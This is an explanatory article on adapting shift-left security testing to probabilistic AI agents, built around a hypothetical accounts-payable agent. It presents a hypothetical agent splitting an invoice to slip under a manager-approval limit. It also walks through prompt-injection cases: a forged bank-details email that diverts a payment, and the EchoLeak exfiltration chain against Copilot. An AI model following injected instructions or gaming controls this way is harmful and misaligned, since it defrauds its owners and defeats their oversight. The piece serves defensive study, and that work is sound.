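# Adapting early vulnerability detection from deterministic software to probabilistic AI agents

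## How does early vulnerability detection work, and what is an AI agent?

Early vulnerability detection means finding security flaws in a program during design, coding and testing, before attackers can reach it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the program's owner has forbidden, such as reading another customer's records or moving money. The software industry calls this practice "shifting left", because diagrams of a software project usually run from planning on the left to release on the right.

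Early vulnerability detection methods were developed for programs whose every step a programmer had written down. In an AI agent, the output of a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text that responds to text with text) determines the next step. How far the older methods carry over to agents is an open question. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked companies and researchers which methods can find an agent's weaknesses during development, and where existing security practice might not suit agents.

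### One flaw and the places to catch it

A company's accounts-payable department, which pays suppliers' invoices, might have a conventional web page where each supplier can look up an order by typing the order's reference number. The orders are stored in a database that accepts commands in a language called SQL. A programmer builds the command by joining pieces of text: a fixed opening that amounts to "find the order whose reference is", a quotation mark, whatever the supplier typed, and a closing quotation mark. This works for an ordinary reference number. But if the typed text contains a quotation mark, the database treats the reference as ending there and interprets the rest as part of the command. Someone who understands this can make the page return every supplier's orders, or delete them.

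This is SQL injection, which is old, well understood and still common. MITRE, the US non-profit that keeps the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, ranked it second in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. The ranking draws on 39,080 recorded vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). Developers can fix the flaw with a short code change, a parameterised query, which sends the command and the typed text to the database separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

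A team can catch the flaw before anyone writes the faulty line. In threat modelling, a structured exercise at the design stage, the team lists the assets the program must protect, the interfaces through which someone could reach them, and the threats to each asset and their likelihood, and then chooses countermeasures. For the order page, the asset is the order table, the interface is the search box, the threat is typed text that alters the command, and the countermeasure is a rule that programmers use only parameterised queries. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes threat modelling as part of Microsoft's process and reports that the company's central security team ranked it above every other part. The ranking was staff opinion, not a measurement, and bug counts would hardly have settled the matter because they don't include the bugs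 that threat modelling prevents.

Once the line exists, a colleague may spot it in code review, where another programmer reads the change before it joins the product. Boehm and Basili (2001) report in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* that peer reviews catch between 31 and 93 percent of defects across studies, with a median of about 60 percent. Those figures cover defects of every kind, not just security flaws, and a reviewer who is checking whether the page shows the right orders may well miss the quotation marks.

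Static analysis tools automate part of the reading by examining code without running it. The simplest tools look for suspicious patterns in one place, which is often not enough here because the typed reference may enter the program in one file, pass through several functions and join the SQL command somewhere else. Taint analysis handles this case. Engineers mark where untrusted data enters (sources) and which operations could do damage (sinks), and the tool traces whether data from a source can reach a sink.

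Facebook built such a tool, Zoncolan, for a codebase of more than 100 million lines. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, written by the company's own engineers, describes how it handles that much code. Zoncolan analyses each function only a few times and keeps a short summary, for instance that the function returns user-controlled text whenever its input contains some, which it reuses wherever other code calls that function. A full pass takes under 30 minutes. Zoncolan found 43.3 percent of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or the bounties Facebook pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The engineers knew of about 11 bugs that it should have caught but missed, and there may be others that nobody has noticed. Like all such tools, it also raises false positives, which are warnings about paths through the code that no real run can take.

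Much of a program's code comes from outside libraries, so the faulty line could be in the library that builds the queries. A dependency scanner lists every outside library and its version, then checks the list against public databases of known vulnerabilities. The scan is quick and needs few resources, but it finds only vulnerabilities that somebody has already reported.

Fuzzing runs the program on many generated inputs to provoke failures. Against the order page, a fuzzer submits thousands of odd strings, and eventually one with a stray quotation mark causes a database syntax error, a good sign that typed text has become part of the command. The syntax error is the oracle here, which is what a test uses to decide whether the program behaved wrongly. Engineers have to build or configure a fuzzer for each file format and network protocol, which Lipner and Howard say is why fuzzers often find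 errors that static tools miss. They concede that the results are "not totally deterministic", since the fuzzer runs for a limited number of cycles and may stop before it reaches the bug.

After the repair, the programmer adds a regression test, which submits the offending text again and checks that the page returns no orders. The release pipeline, a series of automatic steps that builds and tests each change, repeats this test whenever anyone edits the program, and a release gate stops any change that fails. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of the field, describes shifting left in practice as mostly running automated security checks on every code change. The main problems it lists include the time developers spend sorting through false alarms and the delay the scans add.

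Microsoft's process ends with a Final Security Review by a team independent of the developers. For major releases, the review includes penetration testing, in which specialists attack the finished product. Lipner and Howard treat penetration testing as a way to judge whether the product is ready and consider it a poor way to find bugs. If the testers find many, an earlier stage has failed, and the team should return to that stage instead of patching those bugs and shipping.

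### Where the practice came from

Microsoft's process began with a policy change by its leadership. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), Michael Howard recalls explaining security vulnerabilities to Bill Gates at a two-hour meeting in December 2001. The next month, Gates sent the company the "Trustworthy Computing" memo, which made security a priority. In early 2002, product teams held "security pushes", short periods of threat modelling, code review and security testing for products that were already close to completion. According to Microsoft, the company then spread these activities over the whole course of a project, named the result the Security Development Lifecycle, and made it mandatory in 2004. Microsoft now also applies it to AI-assisted programming.

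The early results were encouraging but limited. In the two years after the release of Windows Server 2003, Microsoft issued one security bulletin for its web server component, and it concerned a part that is not installed by default. Lipner and Howard called conclusive claims premature. They compared newer products with older ones without a control group, and the number of bulletins depends partly on how hard outsiders look for vulnerabilities.

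The phrase "shift left" came from software testing. Smith (2001) used it in *Shift-Left Testing*, an article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, to describe a way of organising testers and developers. Larry Smith was a test engineer on Digital/Compaq's version of the Unix operating system. Testers then commonly waited for developers to finish a build before testing it. When the company decided to replace its login system, Smith joined the developers' meetings while they were still writing the specification, and wrote the tests alongside the code. Smith's testing specification required the new code to write certain messages to a log, which took almost no extra effort at that stage and made automatic testing far simpler. Smith's own estimate, from this project alone, is that most builds needed at least 75 percent less test hardware, even with about ten times as much testing.

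Smith, writing about bugs in general, called it "well known" that they are easier and cheaper to fix when detected early. Official guidance now makes the same claim about security. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (2022) says that the earlier a team addresses security, "the less effort and cost is ultimately required" to reach a given level of it (quoted in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, 2024). The draft revision, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), adds that few software development models address security in detail, so teams usually have to add security practices themselves.

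### Are early fixes cheaper?

Boehm and Basili wrote that fixing a software problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than fixing it during requirements and design. This is the figure usually cited, but rarely with their qualifications. They gave a ratio nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems and noted that good architecture can reduce the increase even in large critical ones. *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026) repeats the claim without these qualifications, as 10 to 100 times.

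In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for evidence that defects cost more to fix the later they are found. Nearly every citation they followed led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*, or to related work. The book's famous curve of rising repair costs is based on large 1970s systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, and the underlying data points are not available. Menzies and colleagues found only nine sources that drew on real projects. One later paper listed nine "studies" in support of the effect, but only Boehm's had project data behind it, and several of the others were fictitious examples. Computer Things' *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (2021), an essay on the quality of software research, reports Laurent Bossavit's finding that the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" study behind another popular chart does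 not appear to exist.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers on these projects logged their working time by the minute and recorded, for each defect, the phase that introduced it and the phase that removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it turned up, which gave a time per defect covering discovery, repair and checking. If the Boehm curve held, a defect from the requirements phase should take many times longer to deal with in the late tests, when the team tries out the assembled system, than in the first review. The medians, in minutes, were these:

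| Phase that introduced the defect | First review | Test of single units | Test of combined units | Test of whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Across all the phases compared, no increase in fix time came close to a hundredfold, and only one was statistically significant. Defects introduced during project planning took three times as long to fix when they remained until unit testing (24 minutes rather than 8). Fix times for requirements defects may also have risen. Their median roughly doubled by the late tests, and their 90th percentile rose from 42 minutes to 126, but the times varied so widely that these increases could be due to chance.

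The study has limits that matter for security. All 171 teams used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method with frequent inspections, and the researchers do not claim that the result extends to other teams. About a quarter of the fixes were changes to documentation, and the analysis ignores severity. Most important, the data stop at delivery. Menzies and colleagues answer that the older sources reported steep increases well before delivery, so the absence of a rise in the new data still counts against those sources. That reply is fair with respect to the Boehm curve, but it does not help a security team much, since the team's expensive cases come after release.

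Other evidence is mixed. Menzies and colleagues mention workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM who reported ratios above 100 to 1 for large projects, but also NASA data in which certain noncritical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early and 1.5 hours late. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2020) cites a literature search that found only ten papers that had tested the effect, of which five supported it and five did not. Menzies and Nichols worked on both papers, so the two are not independent. The essay in Computer Things tentatively takes a middle position, that most bugs are quick to fix whenever a team finds them, while a few take many days. Those few tend to be design mistakes, such as features that interact badly.

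For vulnerabilities, repair time was probably never the main problem. After release, the company has to distribute a patch, customers have to install it, and an attacker may have used the flaw in the meantime. None of these studies measured that exposure. The sound reason to look for security flaws early is to find them before someone else does, and it would hold even if every fix took ten minutes no matter when it was made.

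There is also good evidence that timing affects whether developers fix an issue at all. Facebook first ran Infer, another of its analysers, overnight on its whole Android codebase. Engineers picked out 20 to 30 of the issues it found and assigned them to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them, but almost none of those developers acted. When the company instead had Infer comment on each code change during review, the fix rate rose above 70 percent, with the same analysis and the same false positive rate, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*. An earlier Facebook post put the rate at around 80 percent.

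Facebook's developers gave two explanations. An overnight report pulls programmers away from other work, whereas at review they are already thinking about the change. A warning on a fresh change also nearly always reaches the person who caused the problem. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, because Infer reported only newly introduced problems at review, while the overnight list also covered old code. The effect of timing therefore can't be separated from that of relevance. Most of Infer's warnings also concern crashes rather than security, but Zoncolan, the security tool, shows a similar pattern. In one six-month period, its checks at review led to fixes for 211 severe issues, compared with 122 from its scans of the existing codebase, even though the company had switched on only about a third of the tool's categories for review.

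### What an agent is

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which actions to take with the tools it has been given. NIST similarly defines an agent system as "at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. A tool is a function or outside service that the model can call, such as sending an email or running a database query. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that builds its prompts (the text the model receives), runs its tools and stores its memory.

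Suppose the accounts-payable department replaces its web page and much of its clerical work with an agent. It has four tools:

- Read inbox fetches the emails that suppliers send. Anyone who knows the address can put text here.
- Query orders looks up purchase orders in the database.
- Send email writes to suppliers or to colleagues.
- Schedule payment instructs the bank to pay a given amount into a given account on a given date.

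The agent works in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that contains the company's instructions ("pay invoices that match an approved order; ask a manager about any that do not"), descriptions of the four tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with text that names a tool and supplies its inputs, for example a request to read the newest email. Ordinary code in the scaffold recognises the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. For a routine invoice, the model might read the email, query the order, find that the amounts agree, schedule the payment and send the supplier a confirmation. The model produces this sequence one step at a time, without a programmer having written it in advance, and a different email could lead to a different sequence.

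Much of this system is still conventional software. The query tool could contain the same careless line as the code behind the old web page, and the same methods can catch it. NIST separates the risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login mechanisms, from those that come with the model. For the model, it lists hostile data encountered in training or use, deliberately planted backdoors, and harmful behavior that occurs without any tampering.

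The best-known risk from hostile data is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the agent's input as an instruction even though the text comes from someone with no authority to give one. This is called indirect prompt injection when the text arrives in material the agent fetches, such as an email or a web page. For example, an invoice might include a sentence saying that the supplier has changed banks and that this payment should go to a new account. A careful clerk would phone the supplier to check. If the model calls the payment tool with the new account number, the company loses the money even though the scaffold's code worked exactly as its programmer intended.

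### What the standard practices assume

The methods that can catch the SQL flaw rely on different combinations of six assumptions. Ordinary software meets these assumptions imperfectly, but well enough for the methods to work. All six hold less well when a language model chooses the actions, partly because its choices can differ between identical runs and partly because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text.

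1. The flaw is visible in the code. A reviewer or a taint analyser can point to the line where the typed reference joins the SQL command.
2. An engineer can repeat a run. The same odd string, sent to the same version of the page with the same data behind it, produces the same database error, so a fuzzer's discovery can serve for diagnosis and later as a test of the repair.
3. A rule settles what is wrong. A supplier who sees another supplier's orders has seen too much, and a test can check for that mechanically. Smith wanted no test ever to need human judgement in order to run to completion.
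4. Data stays apart from instructions. The parameterised query enforces the separation, and the database then treats whatever the supplier types as a reference number and nothing more.
5. A fix lasts. The repaired line stays repaired until somebody edits it, and sometimes a whole class of flaw disappears: when Facebook's engineers went through past severe bugs, they found that the programming language or a secure framework already prevented most of them from recurring.
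6. The team ships what it tested. Smith leaned on this heavily, testing each patch before it entered the official build and afterwards, for most builds, checking little more than that the build contained the right patch. An unrelated change could in theory have broken something in a configuration that Smith then skipped, but Smith reports that in practice this never happened.

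## What changes when a language model chooses the actions?

Engineers who call a language model "probabilistic" may mean any of four things, and a security test has to handle each of them differently. With the accounts-payable agent, they could look like this:

- Random sampling: the software that runs the model picks each piece of the reply partly by a random draw. The same invoice arrives twice, and the agent pays it the first time and asks a manager the second.
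- Numerical variation: even without the random draw, identical requests can go through slightly different arithmetic. The agent holds a borderline invoice when the test runs at night and pays it when the same test runs at a busy hour.
- Sensitivity to wording: a change that would mean nothing to a clerk changes the action. The agent pays when the email says "total due: 1,200" and goes to a manager when it says "kindly remit 1,200", and it does so on every run.
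- No specification: nothing written down determines what the agent does with inputs that nobody has tried. It has refused changed bank details in fifty English emails, but no document or line of code settles what it will do with one in Portuguese.

Even a perfectly repeatable model, with no sampling or numerical variation, could be sensitive to wording and would have no specification.

### Sampling and temperature

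A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Software called a decoder selects one token and adds it to the text, and then the model computes new scores for the next position.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support agent has only four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

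$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of option $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the developer can usually choose. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest score, and a high one spreads it out:

| Next action | Raw score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
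| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The decoder then draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a draw below 0.637 selects the lookup and a draw above 0.981 selects the denial. A tester who runs this case once will probably see a lookup, while about one customer in fifty gets a denial. At temperature 0, the decoder skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score (greedy decoding).

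A different token often changes only the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but it can make an agent call a different tool, whose result then becomes part of every later prompt.

The random draws are repeatable because they come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called a seed. But the run may still differ if a colleague has edited the purchase order since the last run, because the query tool will return something else. To repeat a run, the team has to reuse the seed and replay the recorded tool results, just as testers of ordinary software replay recorded responses from live databases.

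*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much agents vary between runs of the same task. Six models each ran 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, using simulated tools that always gave the same answer to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. The sequences of tools used in two runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments, or inputs the models gave those tools, were less similar, at 0.69. Of the runs that diverged, 60 percent did so within the first two steps.

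Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict whether the agent completed the task. Much of it was just different wording in a search or a message. That conclusion doesn't carry over to security, because the account number in a payment is also an argument. An agent can call the right tools in the right order and still send money to a thief. The tasks were also ordinary requests with no attacker, and the models (GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 among them) are now old, so the figures are better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it is today.

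### Why temperature zero still gave different answers

Language models often produced different text from the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the cause to how computers add numbers.

A computer stores a limited number of digits for each value. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 is rounded to 1250. This rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, so a different order can change their last digits. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one scores higher.

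Thinking Machines Lab showed that the operations a language model uses to compute its scores generally don't depend on which part of the graphics processor finishes first. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same processor, gave exactly the same result each time. The usual explanation for the changing order of additions, that the processor does many at once and combines them in whatever order they finish, is therefore mostly wrong for language models.

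A language model can respond differently to the same request depending on which other requests the server processes with it. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic (kernels) split up their sums differently depending on the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is. The server would produce exactly the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no single customer controls what the others send.

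In the laboratory's main experiment, a large open model called Qwen3-235B answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Both are true, so the experiment shows that outputs diverge, but not how often an agent would act differently.

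The engineers fixed this by making the kernels batch-invariant, meaning that the kernels add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. They had to rewrite three operations, the hardest of which was attention, in which the model combines information from different positions in the text. For long texts, the new attention routine splits the sum into pieces of a fixed size, whereas the existing routines varied the number of pieces with the load. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

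Making a model's output repeatable slows it down. In the laboratory's test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, adopted the method and reduced the average slowdown to about 34 percent. One test prompt had produced 18 distinct outputs in 50 trials without the method, but every prompt produced only one with it. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, which makes runs repeatable above temperature zero. The developers still recommend the mode mainly for debugging. A later project, LLM-42, generates text the fast way, verifies it and rolls back where necessary, which mostly limits the slowdown to requests that need repeatability. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes from this work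 that exact repetition is a "tractable engineering problem", not a fundamental limit.

The problem has a known solution, but many teams don't benefit from it. A company that rents a model through a provider's service cannot replace the provider's kernels, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes regression suites that wrongly assume greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same input.

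This matters more when the decision is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several processors, models and batch sizes, and found significant variation for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible variation near 0 or 1. If the model gives "ask a manager" a probability of 0.999, the server's load will hardly ever change the outcome. A change is more likely on invoices where the model is nearly undecided.

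### Is randomness the main trouble?

If the company uses batch-invariant kernels, sets the temperature to zero and replays recorded tool results, the agent does exactly the same thing each time it receives the same email. When a tester finds an email that diverts a payment, a colleague can then reproduce the failure, find the step where the agent went wrong, and check whether a new prompt prevents it.

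It does much less for the emails that passed. On the old order page, one test with a stray quotation mark could stand for a huge number of inputs, because the database's documentation and the code of a parameterised query both imply that every typed string gets the same treatment. There is no comparable reason to expect a model to treat two emails alike. The agent may refuse "we have changed banks" and accept "please note our updated remittance details", and a reviewer can't find this out by reading a branch in the code. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> sequences of just 20 tokens, and most invoice emails are longer.

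Small differences in input can greatly change a model's results. Yagubyan cites Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found large swings from superficial changes in prompt formatting. *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, by da Silveira, Vega Centeno Olivera and colleagues, also lists this brittleness separately from random variation. The two problems are separate because an agent that always responds the same way to an identical prompt can still be brittle.

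*Nondeterminism's not the problem*, a programmer's essay about AI-written code, makes this argument most directly. Suppose a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, chose at random where in the processor to hold each value. Its output would differ every time but would still be correct, because every version would do what the programming language promises. Java has an 892-page specification of such promises. A prompt has none, so a model that always gives the same answer to it is no more trustworthy than one whose answers vary.

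The essay is right about trust but goes too far in calling determinism "completely irrelevant". A fault that appears in one run out of fifty is harder to find and diagnose than one that appears in every run. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case at temperature 1, a single test has a 98 percent chance of missing the denial. A passing test also provides some evidence about other inputs. An agent that has refused altered bank details in a thousand varied emails will probably refuse them in the next email of the same kind, but an attacker looks for an email of a different kind.

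The security researcher Thomas Dullien made the opposing case in a 2026 talk, arguing that release pipelines test once because they presume stable meaning. A conventional pipeline runs each test once per change and records a pass as a fact about that version, which makes sense only if the program will do the same thing when it runs again. If it may not, the pass is a single observation, and a pipeline that relies on it can approve a change that fails one time in ten.

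*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, also argues that determinism matters, and ties it to preserving a program's meaning. A compiler may change how a program carries out an addition, but if it changed what the program does, everyone would call that a bug. Language models come with no such guarantee. The firm's own example, however, suggests that the guarantee matters more than the determinism. Its engineer asked three leading models to translate a one-line function from C into Python. All three gave the same answer, but it was not a faithful translation, because adding 1 to the largest possible integer has no defined result in C and produces a larger integer in Python.

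Much of the disagreement goes away once "stable meaning" is split into two assumptions. A pipeline that tests an input once assumes that the input will give the same result next time and that it represents many untested inputs. Dullien's objection is correct about pipelines as teams have built them, because sampling alone breaks the first assumption. Teams can restore that assumption with slower kernels and a fixed seed, or compensate by running the test more often, but no setting restores the second. A team that achieved perfect repeatability and kept its old test suite would see its tests pass consistently but know little more about the emails it had not tried. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), from the security consultancy NVISO, describes a similar unease among teams whose tests pass and whose coverage looks good, but who can't say what they have validated.

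A security test also doesn't need identical output. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes whether an agent succeeds or fails consistently from whether it takes the same path each time. The accounts-payable agent could query the order before or after it messages the supplier, and word the message differently on every run, without breaking any rule. But no run may send money to an unapproved account.

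### Flaky tests as a precedent

Conventional programs don't always give the same result on every run either. In a race, two parts of a program run at the same time and the result depends on which acts first. For example, two clerks might approve the same invoice in the same second. If the program checks the invoice for both clerks before marking it as paid, it finds the invoice unpaid each time and pays the supplier twice. A test of such code may pass on one run and fail on the next, even though the program hasn't changed. Programmers call such a test flaky.

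Teams generally treat flakiness as a defect to remove. Nathan Sobo, a co-founder of the code editor Zed, explains in *CI in the Era of AI* (2025) that Zed tests features that several people use at once by simulating events in many random orders. When one order causes a failure, the engineers can replay it exactly until they understand the failure. Before Zed added features based on language models, its automatic tests were fully deterministic. For the new features, the company added evaluations that allow for varying results.

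The easier response to a flaky test is to run it again and accept any pass. A programmer's blog post, *evals are not flaky tests* (2025), explains that this is reasonable when the team's own code is deterministic and the occasional failure comes from an outside service that was briefly unavailable. The retry then filters out noise from something the team was not testing. With an agent, the variation comes from the agent itself, which is what the team is testing. A test that passes 90 percent of the time passes 99.9 percent of the time if the pipeline allows three attempts. If a bad change to the prompt then cuts the true rate to 50 percent, the pipeline still shows a pass 87.5 percent of the time. Retrying is the wrong way to test a security rule, because the discarded run may be the one in which the agent paid the attacker.

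Developers' practice of eliminating inconsistent behavior still applies to the scaffold, the tools and the test environment, where variation is usually a defect, but it applies only partly to the model. A developer can lower the temperature or fix the seed for a test, but if the released agent samples at temperature 1, a test at temperature zero covers only the most likely path and will miss the refusal that one customer in fifty receives. Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, remarks in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development* that software engineering is unusual in working with deterministic machines, and that language models may change that.

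### No boundary between data and instructions

A parameterised query protects the order page because the database determines the command's structure before it processes what the supplier typed, and then uses that text only as the reference number. The text can change which order the database searches for, but it cannot turn a search into a deletion.

A language model has no such gap. The company's instructions and the supplier's email reach it in one sequence of tokens, and it computes its scores from the whole sequence. Hydari and Iqbal's account of attention shows that position gives no protection, because the calculation that scores the next token can use information from every earlier position. The same calculation processes "Pay only into the account on file" and "we have changed banks, please use the account below", and either can raise or lower the score of the token that begins a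 payment.

The scaffold can put markers around the email and state that everything between them is data, but the markers and the statement are also tokens, like the email itself. Developers can also train a model to disregard commands in fetched material. Both measures make the model less likely to follow such commands, whereas the database enforces a rule that holds for every string.

The boundary would be hard to build in because the agent's job requires the email to affect what it does. An invoice should lead to a payment, a question to a reply, and a complaint to a message to a manager. On the order page, the programmer had already chosen the action, and the supplier's text supplied only a value. The company wants the supplier's text to help determine the agent's action, but only within limits that nobody has defined exactly. Controls outside the model can limit the damage, for example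 by refusing payments to accounts that are not on file, but they do not make the model separate the two kinds of text.

Making the model repeatable does not narrow this gap, and it may even help an attacker. An attacker who can test emails on a copy of a perfectly repeatable agent, with the same prompt and tool results, needs to find only one that diverts a payment, and can then expect it to work on the real agent the first time.

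## What counts as a vulnerability in an agent, and how does a test recognise one?

When an accounts-payable agent sends money to a thief, the flaw may lie in its code, the tools the company gave it, or the model's behavior. Security specialists disagree about whether a model's tendency to misbehave counts as a vulnerability. A team testing for any of these flaws also needs a way to tell a bad run from a good one, which is harder with an agent than with deterministic software such as an order page.

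### Three kinds of flaw

The familiar kind of vulnerability is a coding error in the scaffold or in a tool. Suppose the payment tool should require a manager's approval for any amount above 5,000, but its code compares amounts as text. "10000" then sorts before "5000" because 1 comes before 5, so the tool pays an invoice for 10,000 without approval. The flaw exists however well the model behaves, an engineer can point to the faulty line, and the same call gives the same wrong result every time.

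A combination of permissions can be a vulnerability even when no line of code is faulty. The agent reads email from anyone, looks up every supplier's orders and sends email. It needs all three tools for its job, and the programmer may have written each one correctly, but together they let a stranger's email cause the agent to send one supplier's prices to a competitor. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Sending email is a sensitive operation that becomes a vulnerability when the team combines it with the other two. The team can see this combination in a list of the agent's tools before running the agent.

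A model's tendency to misbehave shows up only as a rate over repeated runs. Suppose a team runs the agent 1,000 times on emails announcing changed bank details, and it pays the new account in 20 runs and asks a manager in the rest. The team has measured a failure rate of about 2 percent, where the failure rate is the probability that one run in a stated situation breaks a stated security rule. A claim about the agent's security should include both the situation and the rule, which "the agent is 98 percent secure" leaves out.

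This kind of flaw doesn't require an attacker. NIST lists harmful behavior without tampering alongside attacks and backdoors. Such behavior can threaten confidentiality (whether data stay secret), availability (whether systems keep running) or integrity (whether records stay correct). One of NIST's examples is specification gaming, in which a model meets its goal as literally stated but in a way its owner did not want. Suppose the company tells the agent to clear all invoices by the end of the month, and the manager who approves large payments is away. The agent splits an invoice for 10,000 into three payments that each fall below the limit. The supplier is honest and nobody has injected malicious instructions, yet the agent has bypassed a financial control. A test suite made up entirely of hostile emails would not test for this.

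A single theft can involve all of these flaws. The model follows the fraudulent email in 2 percent of runs, the payment tool accepts any account number, and the faulty comparison lets the payment bypass the manager.

### Weaknesses and numbered vulnerabilities

The security industry keeps two public registers. CWE, the catalogue behind the Top 25 ranking, lists types of mistakes. CVE gives each flaw in a specific product a number, so that vendors and customers know they are discussing the same one. According to NVIDIA's summary of CVE policy, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

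MITRE's *CWE-1427*, added in November 2024, covers products that build prompts from untrusted outside data so that the model fails to distinguish the data from the developer's directives. In one example, an application takes two catalogue numbers and asks a chatbot to explain the difference between the entries. A user types a number followed by a request for pirate verse, and the chatbot writes it. The fix is a few lines of code that accept only text in the form of a catalogue number.

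MITRE rates this sort of input cleaning as highly effective. That is right for its example, where the input is a catalogue number with a fixed form, but probably not for most agents, which handle free text such as a supplier's email. In another of MITRE's examples, an agent's instructions contain a secret, and the suggested improvement is to add an instruction never to reveal it. MITRE concedes that it takes thorough testing and continuous monitoring to confirm the behavior is gone, a caveat that a parameterised query doesn't need, and it advises running the same test case several times.

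The category also fits the accounts-payable agent imperfectly. MITRE warns that when a product builds prompts from third-party material it should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection, the root cause may be a different weakness. Two analysts could therefore reasonably classify the bank-details email under different weaknesses. This ambiguity may be one reason GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists only 19 vulnerabilities in the category, the newest from August 2026.

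The newest record describes a flaw in a package of agent tools from Amazon, where prompt injection could bypass the step that asks for consent before the agent runs a system command. The flaw affects versions before 0.8.0. An earlier record in GCVE, for the software development platform GitLab, also lists the versions from which an attacker could extract private material. A customer can compare these numbers with the installed version and update. But if the flaw is a behaviour that occurs 2 percent of the time, no version number can separate flawed models from sound ones, because the next model may only reduce the rate to 0.5 percent.

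The best-known case with a CVE number is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how an outsider could send one email that, when the employee later asked Copilot a question, made Copilot's answer send internal data to the outsider's server. The employee didn't have to click on anything. A co-founder of the security company Aim Security told Fortune (2025) that the company spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. Aim reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May and published the CVE number in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone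 had used the flaw maliciously.

The model followed text in an email, but other parts of the system also failed. A detector of injected instructions missed the email, a filter left an outside address in the answer, and the restrictions on which sites the chat window could contact had a gap. Reddy and Gujral match nearly every step of the attack to a standard category of web application flaw as well as to one for language models. They also say that Microsoft now strips certain links and images from incoming content and reportedly lets customers keep outside email away from Copilot in some contexts. None of these changes requires the model to stop following instructions in emails. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of its kind in a production system, whereas Willison saw it as an extended variant of an attack already familiar from a dozen products. His description suggests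 that developers keep assembling the same combination of permissions.

### What vendors accept as a security bug

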